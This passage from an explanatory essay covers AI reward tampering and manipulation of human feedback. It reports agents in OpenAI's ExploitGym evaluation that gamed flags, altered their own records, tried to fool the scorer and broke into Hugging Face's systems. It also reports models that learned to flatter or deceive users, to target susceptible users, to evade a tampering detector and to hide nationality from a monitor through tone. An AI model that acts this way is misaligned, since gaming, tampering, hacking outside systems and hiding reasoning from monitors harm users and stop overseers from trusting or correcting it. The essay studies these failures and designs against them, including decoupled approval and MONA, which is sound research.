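The following month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on August 26, the same day that METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

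The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which serves as proof of success. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible by accident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

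Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. Submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and many joined the attack hoping to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so these efforts didn't improve their scores.

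Different parts of this episode need different names:

| What the agents did | What came of it | Gaming, tampering or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Produced flags without using the intended weakness | A perfect score for any agent that submitted one | Gaming |
| Built easier versions of the programs they had to attack | They never got these into the evaluation | Attempted tampering |
| Altered small parts of their own records | OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records | Attempted tampering |
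| Broke into Hugging Face | They found no general way to fool the scorer | Neither, though partly in preparation for tampering |

Replacing the program with an easier one counts as attempted tampering because the program is part of the test, just as the exam is part of the tutor's reward process.

The incident is better evidence than the earlier experiments of how agents behave in natural conditions, because OpenAI had not given the agents access to the scorer or designed the tasks to see whether they would tamper with it. But OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for its customers. It found afterwards that its usual instructions and software can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems during this evaluation.

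A causal influence diagram of OpenAI's evaluation would have had no arrow from the agents' records to their scores, and therefore would have shown no incentive to alter the records. The agents altered them anyway, because they planned from a mistaken idea of how OpenAI scored them. Designers who remove a path to the reward may also have to make sure the agent knows the path is gone.

### Where the reports differ

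In its technical report, OpenAI describes the episode as reward hacking in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. The difference affects how to classify the case, because stealing answers is gaming, while studying the scorer to fool it is a step towards tampering.

METR had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as showing some interest in the scorer and 89 as showing some interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. Roughly 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer and 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI also acknowledges that the supposed check kept many agents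 going after they had found the right flag, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

METR and OpenAI disagree more clearly about the records. METR found altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR examined, but METR guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have used similar transcripts. The disagreement needs to be resolved because developers rely on such records to find out how an agent earned its score.

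The reports also cast doubt on a suggestion Fortune (2026) made in July, that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. METR examined a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

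METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR can't rule out that its account was misleading.

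### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get a passing score on an evaluation, so we can't conclude that they wanted reward. An agent might pursue a score because it values reward, or because it has learned to finish whatever task it is given.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. This makes the simplest explanation, that each agent cared only about its own score, less likely. However, several of these agents had already decided that their own chances were poor, so they may not have given up much. Another agent called off its experiment because the risk to its own task was too high.

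OpenAI's account of the training could explain the behaviour without assuming that the model wanted reward. OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. This was gaming, but it strengthened a habit of searching the surroundings for a way around the problem. An agent with that habit and an impossible task might well end up investigating its scorer. METR has not verified this explanation, because its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

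There is more direct evidence that some models aim to satisfy what scores them. Apollo Research describes experiments that led versions of OpenAI's o3 to believe a grader would reward something users or developers didn't want. Before safety training, these versions often did what they believed the grader would reward. In an example from OpenAI, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 after seeing a note that a grader rewarded even numbers. OpenAI warns that a model can act on such beliefs without putting them into words, so reading an agent's reasoning, as METR did, isn't a reliable way to measure this tendency.

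Running this kind of experiment on the research model behind the attack could show whether it shared the tendency. But METR could not query that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to research.

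## When does learning from people become influence over them?

The tutor can change its learner's ratings by teaching her, without touching any code and without anyone intending it. When her ratings go up, the school needs to know whether the tutor has learned more about her or has changed her.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

Armstrong and colleagues make this distinction precise for an agent that starts out unsure of its reward function and learns it from its history of actions and observations. Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which he should be. The parent's answer determines his reward function. Banking is the easier career, so the banker's reward function, $R_B$, gives 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1.

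Suppose the child already knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". He does best to ask his mother, but he learns nothing from her answer, and he has chosen his own goal by choosing whom to ask.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can shift the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate functions, weighted by the chance of ending up with each. If the child's mother says "banker" with probability $p$, asking her gives the expected reward function

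$$p\,R_B + (1-p)\,R_D$$

which is worth $1 + 9p$ to him. The same formula applies to his father. If the probabilities are 0.7 for his mother and 0.4 for his father, asking her is worth 7.3 and asking him 4.6, so the child can push the result towards banking. The process is unriggable only if both parents are equally likely to say "banker".

Even then, his choice can matter. Suppose each parent tosses a separate coin. Half the time they disagree, and his career then depends on whom he asks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent cannot alter, fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history $h$ serves only as evidence about those facts:

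$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, the process meets this condition, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. With separate coins it fails, because there is a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, a child who has asked his mother is certain of $R_B$, so $R_B$ must have probability 1, but a child who has asked his father is certain of $R_D$, so $R_B$ must have probability 0.

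| How the parents answer | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| She says "banker", he says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence about a fixed fact to favour one answer on average. The reverse isn't always true, as the coin example shows. But for any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, that has the same expected reward function and so leads to the same optimal behaviour.

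This equivalence does not stop an agent from manipulating an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward function is meant to favour its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets a point if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

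### Paying for an easier goal

An agent with a riggable learning process may act against every goal it could end up with. Suppose again that the child knows what each parent will say, but asking his mother now lowers his score by 1 point under either reward function. He still asks her, because that gives him $10 - 1 = 9$ as a banker, while asking his father gives him 1 as a doctor. Yet asking his father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. He gives up a point in order to be judged by the banker's function, under which he can score more.

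Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that an agent maximising the process's value does do this.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid where an agent could ask the mother or the father whether to be a banker or a doctor. The answer set its reward function, which was an even mixture of the two until it asked. Money for a banker, worth 10, lay one step from the start, a stethoscope for a doctor lay one step the other way, and each step took 0.1 off the score. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before it took the money. The detour lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5, but her answer counted only once the agent had heard it. When both parents would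 say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money, which was worth 5 under the mixture, so it scored 4.9. By the doctor's function, which was the correct one, it scored −0.1, and taking the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

A tutor could fail in similar ways. If it gets an easier course to teach whenever the learner says she only wants to chat, it might ask her what she wants just after she fails a quiz. If complaining about the chatting would bring back the grammar lessons, it might never ask whether she is bored.

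Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, meaning that the agent can steer what it learns. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, who rely on users' feedback to keep correcting the reward function, because the agent could influence that feedback. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it plans. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing from having an easier one later.

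### When preferences change

The child's parents never change their minds. Learners do, and their tutor is often the cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. In addition to the ordinary state $s_t$, they include the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, meaning any beliefs, wants and emotions that affect how she judges things. The agent's action $a_t$ affects both, through the probabilities

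$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be worth different amounts to a person at different times. The agent influences the person if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into someone who scores it at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the system loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so its total is positive from the third step on. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always does, so no policy is best by both standards. A designer who wants the system to satisfy Bob therefore has to choose between his original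 and converted preferences.

### Whose ratings should count?

The tutor's designer faces the same decision. Suppose the tutor gives ten lessons, and each can be conversation, drills or flattery, meaning easy exercises and lavish praise. Five lessons of drills would bring the learner to value drills, and two of flattery would bring her to enjoy flattery, while conversation leaves her tastes alone. Here is how each version of her would rate one lesson out of ten, with invented numbers:

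| Version of the learner | Conversation | Drills | Flattery | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In week one | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After drills | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| After flattery | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If the school counts her rating at the time of each lesson, ten lessons of flattery score $2 \times 4 + 8 \times 9 = 80$, conversation scores 60 and drills 55. Compared with conversation, flattery loses 2 points in each of the first two lessons and gains 3 in each later one, so its total overtakes conversation's at lesson four. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change. An agent that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person can give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one. They point out that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time pursue this objective.

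The school could instead ask her to rate the whole course at the end. People often judge better in retrospect, and drills now rightly score higher than conversation, 80 to 60, but flattery scores highest at 90. This option constrains the tutor least, because it ignores what she wanted before the tutor changed her. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this option, since people compare responses after reading them.

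Her week-one preferences are a safer standard in one respect. They give conversation 60, flattery 40 and drills 30, so the tutor gains nothing by making her easier to please. But it will also never give her the drills that she would have come to value, a problem Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. The standard doesn't rule out influence either. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was. The standard resembles Schmidhuber's principle, which removes an agent's reason to tamper with its reward function but not every reason to change the person that function came from.

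A system that counts only the present lesson's rating also chooses conversation here, because the learner doesn't like flattery at first. If the learner enjoyed praise from the start, the system would give only praise. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example of influence that raises reward immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looked further ahead would avoid it. The short horizon of systems like OpenClaw-RL therefore protects against slow manipulation but not against manipulation that works immediately.

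The school could instead use the preferences she would have developed without the tutor, but that gives up on improving her judgement beyond what would have happened anyway. It could forbid the tutor from changing her preferences at all, but that would rule out a good deal of teaching, since a cognitive state includes beliefs. It could also declare one version of her correct, perhaps the one who has come to value drills. Carroll and colleagues have no objection if the choice is a good one, but the school can't use their model to make it, and Derek's case shows that even a tutor serving the chosen version might lead her away from it.

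They propose accepting only policies that every version of the person would like at least as much as having no system, and then choosing one of these that no other acceptable policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. They admit that this is often too cautious, because doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. In the tutor's case, the rule rejects ten lessons of conversation because the flattered learner would prefer no lessons. It accepts five lessons of conversation and five of flattery, because every version of the learner prefers that mix to no lessons, by 50 points to 40 in week one, 35 to 30 after drills, and 65 to 50 after flattery. So a rule designed to prevent bad influence accepts a course that is half flattery, in order to satisfy a learner who would exist only if the tutor had flattered her.

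Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain somewhat hopeful because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

### Training on simulated users

These arguments assume an agent that finds the best policy for its objective. Real training is much less thorough, so the agent might never discover manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that simulated users had rated especially well or badly. The model had already received safety training and behaved well at first in most of the tests.

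The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one test, users were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated the model well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the dangers when someone asked whether to try something harmful. This last test was unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated users always had a good experience if they went ahead.

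Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first test with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to identify these users from the information it was given about them, and encouraged their drug habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Being rare does little to protect susceptible users. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and encouragement raises their ratings from 0.4 to 0.9 but lowers everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.1. A model that encouraged everybody would lose about 0.68 per conversation on average, while one that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain 0.01. The average gain is tiny, but the model gains 0.5 in each conversation where it does harm and loses nothing in the other users' ratings.

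Paid raters are less exposed to this than users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that are common among raters. An AI tutor that has followed one learner for months has detailed information about her particular weaknesses. Moving from expert ratings to long relationships with users, as Silver and Sutton propose, would therefore give an agent much better information about whom it can mislead and how.

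The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more and stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which is harder to detect than a lie.

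Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests but didn't stop the targeted harm. To detect it, a developer would have to look at conversations like the ones in training, and probably compare how the model treats different people.

These experiments involved no real people, partly for ethical reasons, so they don't show how many people would reward this kind of behaviour. They do show that a model trained with an ordinary method can learn to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist. Williams and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues with real participants, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

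### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to the experiment on real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

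A small change in weights can suddenly switch which reply gets more reward. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.6 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the frank reply gets more reward when $w$ is below one half, and the flattering one gets more when $w$ is above it. A developer who raised $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55 would probably think of it as a small adjustment, even though it would make the flattering reply the one with more reward.

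OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It had no specific test for flattery. The user trial was unlikely to detect the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in it.

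The episode is good evidence that user ratings can favour flattery in a deployed system, but weaker evidence that they caused the flattery in this case, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effects worse.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, in real conversations, users rated exchanges that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions more favourably than the average exchange. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, but well below average when the distortion had already affected their value judgements or actions. This is plausibly because people can't object to a false belief while they still hold it, although they can regret something they did.

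OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where users eventually see through the flattery, as with clickbait, but it won't help where they never do. In the tutor's case, asking the learner at the end of the course made flattery score higher.

The behaviour that ratings encourage depends on when people give them, so ratings do not always favour flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. Users' affection was real, but they tended to express it as they ended a conversation, so the models learned to say goodbye. The models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the most heavily trained model sometimes said "Bye!" on every turn.

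### Shaping the choices people get

An agent can also affect what it learns from people without changing their minds. Developers often ask a model for several answers, have people pick the best, and train a reward model on their choices. Suppose an AI tutor's good explanations all recommend a certain textbook and its poor ones don't. Raters choose the good explanations for their clarity, but their choices don't record the reason, so the reward model also learns to favour the textbook.

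In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that responded to prompts containing "can you" with a mixture of good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters. In 41% of comparisons, it chose an answer that mentioned AI over one that didn't, and in 0.12% it did the reverse. In a survey of real people, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. After training on the comparisons, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%, although the raters had no preference for the word.

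In further tests, the same process amplified sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and talk of self-preservation. In these tests, Hahm and colleagues generated up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of training the model further. This selection amplified mentions of AI even when the reward model came from elsewhere and did not favour the word, because the answers that contained it were better. The effect disappeared when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

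The flaw can also spread to other models through the data. Hahm and colleagues took two models without the flaw and trained them with a reward model based on the flawed model's comparisons. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Existing remedies reduced the amplification only by giving up some of the improvement in quality, and a proposed detection method had a false positive rate of 56%.

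This resembles a riggable process, because what the agent does affects which reward function it ends up with. But the agent in Armstrong and colleagues' examples steers towards a function that is easier to satisfy, while Hahm and colleagues' model had no such purpose and didn't need to know it was in training. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word and good answers, and say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Some link between good answers and irrelevant habits seems likely in any model, but how strong it usually is matters a great deal.

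### Influence without a plan

Williams and colleagues' model varied its answers at random, and training reinforced whatever had preceded a good rating, so the model did not need to work out what would sway its users. A susceptible user would rate a slightly indulgent answer a little higher, the next round of training would start from a slightly more indulgent model, and the answers would drift towards encouragement.

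There is also some evidence of planning, but it is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning where users couldn't see it. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often supported deceiving them for their supposed benefit. It rarely included a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do, and caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

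Whether an agent plans its influence on people matters for prevention. A causal influence diagram can help change what an agent plans for, but training can still reward a tutor for flattering its learner, even if the tutor never considers her ratings. Searching the tutor's reasoning for a plan to manipulate her would also miss the problem, since it might sincerely describe its praise as encouragement.

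So far, the evidence for influence without a plan comes from short conversations. Williams and colleagues mostly used one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make long campaigns of influence more effective, but their results don't demonstrate such campaigns. A developer could still produce one without better methods by comparing versions of a tutor over several months and keeping the version with the most satisfied learners.

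### Teaching and manipulation

Since a tutor's job is to change its learner, the school needs a way to tell good influence from bad, and ratings can't provide one. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same influence can seem desirable if we change the story in Bob's example but keep the rewards. For example, the system might introduce him to exercise, which he dreads now but would love later. An agent given only the rewards has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

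The school therefore has to look at how the change came about. The flattered learner is pleased because she believes hardly anyone gets further in ten weeks. If the school told her the truth and asked her to rate the course again, her rating would probably fall. The school could tell the learner who has come to value drills everything about how the tutor planned her lessons, and she would have no reason to change her mind. The same test would expose the assistant that lied about a booking. The test is less useful for Bob, who might hear exactly how the system converted him and be grateful.

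The school could also ask the learner in advance whether she accepts drills that she may dislike for a few weeks. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express a preference about how one's own preferences should change, and they suggest adding a way to do so. Her consent would give the tutor some authority to continue when she complains in week two, but it is harder to say how much. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a takeaway. She consented in advance and nobody has deceived her, but the assistant still has to decide which instruction to follow.

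## Which designs keep the agent from controlling its own reward?

A school can't fully prevent a tutor from influencing its student's opinions, and it may not notice if the tutor alters a record. But it can choose a training method under which the tutor gains little by doing either. Several methods do this by removing a link between what the agent does and how training scores it. They usually lose some of the advantages of environmental reward, above all the chance to learn from results nobody foresaw.

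### Asking about a different action

When a tutor overwrites a mark, the inflated reward arrives right afterward, so training makes overwriting more likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues break this connection in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) by asking for feedback on an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. The feedback is a supervisor's approval, which already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent can use a discount factor of 0, as TAMER did.

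In the simpler of their two algorithms, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$: an action $a$ to carry out and an action $k$ to ask about.
2. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. The supervisor gives $k$ an approval of $\delta(s,k)$. Any interference in the new state adds an amount $c_{s'}$, so the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
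4. Training changes the policy's parameters by $\alpha\,[\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

The interference depends on $a$, which the agent drew separately from $k$. On average it therefore raises the feedback on every possible question by the same amount, and a uniform rise cancels out, because a policy can't make all its actions more likely at once:

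$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

Suppose the tutor teaches half the time and edits the school's record the other half. The supervisor rates teaching 1 and editing 0, but editing adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. In ordinary training, teaching earns 1 and editing earns 10. With decoupled approval, the tutor is just as likely to be editing the record when it asks about teaching as when it asks about editing, so the feedback averages 6 for teaching and 5 for editing. The edits inflate both averages by 5, so teaching still leads by 1 point, even if the supervisor never notices them.

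The cancellation fails if editing raises only the feedback on questions about editing, as it might if the tutor inserted an essay in favour of editing into the supervisor's reading. In the example, feedback would then average 5 for editing and 1 for teaching. But if the tutor edited only one time in twenty, feedback on editing would average 0.5, and training would still favour teaching. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work. No method could learn from the feedback if interference replaced all of it with the same number.

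### Blocks that store the reward

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so researchers can't use them to test whether it would tamper with its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world without such a channel. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other corrupts it from then on.

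In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opened a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
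| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from them, so decoupled approval seems to have removed almost all of the incentive to do so. A version based on Q-learning did less well, tampering in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% without decoupling. Much of the improvement came from approval and the short horizon. Agents that asked about the action they had carried out mostly collected apples as intended, but threw any block they came across on the way.

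The detector was a neural network that recognised every episode of tampering by an agent trained without the detector. An agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend penalising detected tampering only alongside a method that gives undetected tampering no reward.

The experiment made supervision easy by using a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, so a person judging one action per second without stopping would need more than three years to supply that much feedback. The person would also have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, which means predicting their consequences. Decoupled approval is therefore a form of human prejudgement, and it brings back the ceiling that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

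### Second opinions

The household robot that gets a perfect reward reading in the shower can't discover the error by returning to the shower, but it could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward showering should get. Everitt and colleagues (2017) show that when reward is corrupted, such feedback about states other than the current one can make the true reward learnable again.

Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback an agent receives there. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets a reading of that reward while in a state known to be safe, or readings from more than $2q$ different states. If $q$ is 2, five readings are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the rest will agree. Under these conditions, an agent that pursues true reward eventually loses almost none of it per step, whereas with ordinary feedback it could do nearly as badly as possible.

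This supports Silver and Sutton's wish to draw on many sources, provided those sources can report on situations the agent isn't in. Everitt and colleagues suggest stories, which can describe almost anything, and careful human evaluations made while the agent is back in the laboratory. The sources must also fail independently. An exam result and a satisfaction report don't check each other if both pass through a record that the tutor can edit. Five teachers are no better than one if all of them mistake six memorised letters for fluency. The theorem deals with faults that depend on the agent's situation, so it doesn't cover a mistaken belief that the teachers hold in every situation.

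### A locked room

A designer can also delay any benefit from tampering until it no longer matters to the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) places an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If she opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining rewards are 0. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward and can't affect the outside world until that episode is over, so it gains nothing from taking control of the outside world.

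The agent might still misunderstand its reward, much as an agent might confuse a box with the camera that films it. It could believe that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell holds, which fits all past rewards if nobody has ever altered the cell. It could also believe that it can trick the operator into starting a process that alters the cell after she leaves.

Cohen and colleagues discourage the agent from controlling its own reward by giving less initial weight to models that need more memory to work out what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells gets a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. If tracking the outside world as well as the room always takes extra memory, the agent will probably eventually settle on models in which outside events can't affect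 the current episode's reward. The probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The evidence for this assumption about memory is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard, where successful agents used more memory in larger environments.

The operator inside the room is as open to manipulation as any other teacher. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent would aim for convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that she could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They think people could deal with this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. This is reasonable where errors can be discovered without serious harm. But they also expect the agent to become far better than people at earning reward, and an operator who believes a faulty proposal will take it out of the room and perhaps act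 on it.

No real computer could run the algorithm, because it has to consider models of the whole world. The room also doesn't suit the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton have in mind, since a ten-week Italian course would require locking the learner in for ten weeks.

### MONA

A more practical design keeps the short horizon and does without the room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only

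$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

at each step, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions. In a causal influence diagram, the agent has an incentive to control the reward and approval for its present step, but none to set up a higher reward for a later one.

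Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks of two steps each. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, often all with the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, trivial tests brought no extra reward when the model wrote them, so it didn't learn the trick. It earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected how it learned.

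The second task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

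In both tasks, MONA prevented a trick that the overseer couldn't detect, which is an advantage over adding penalties. But the tasks had only two steps, far fewer than an assistant would take over months of work.

A third test, with longer episodes, used a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original experiment's published data that an agent trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never cheated, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

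The approval in that test was exact. When Heath replaced it with approval from a simple model trained on examples, the best agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether learned approval is safe enough.

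### What MONA gives up

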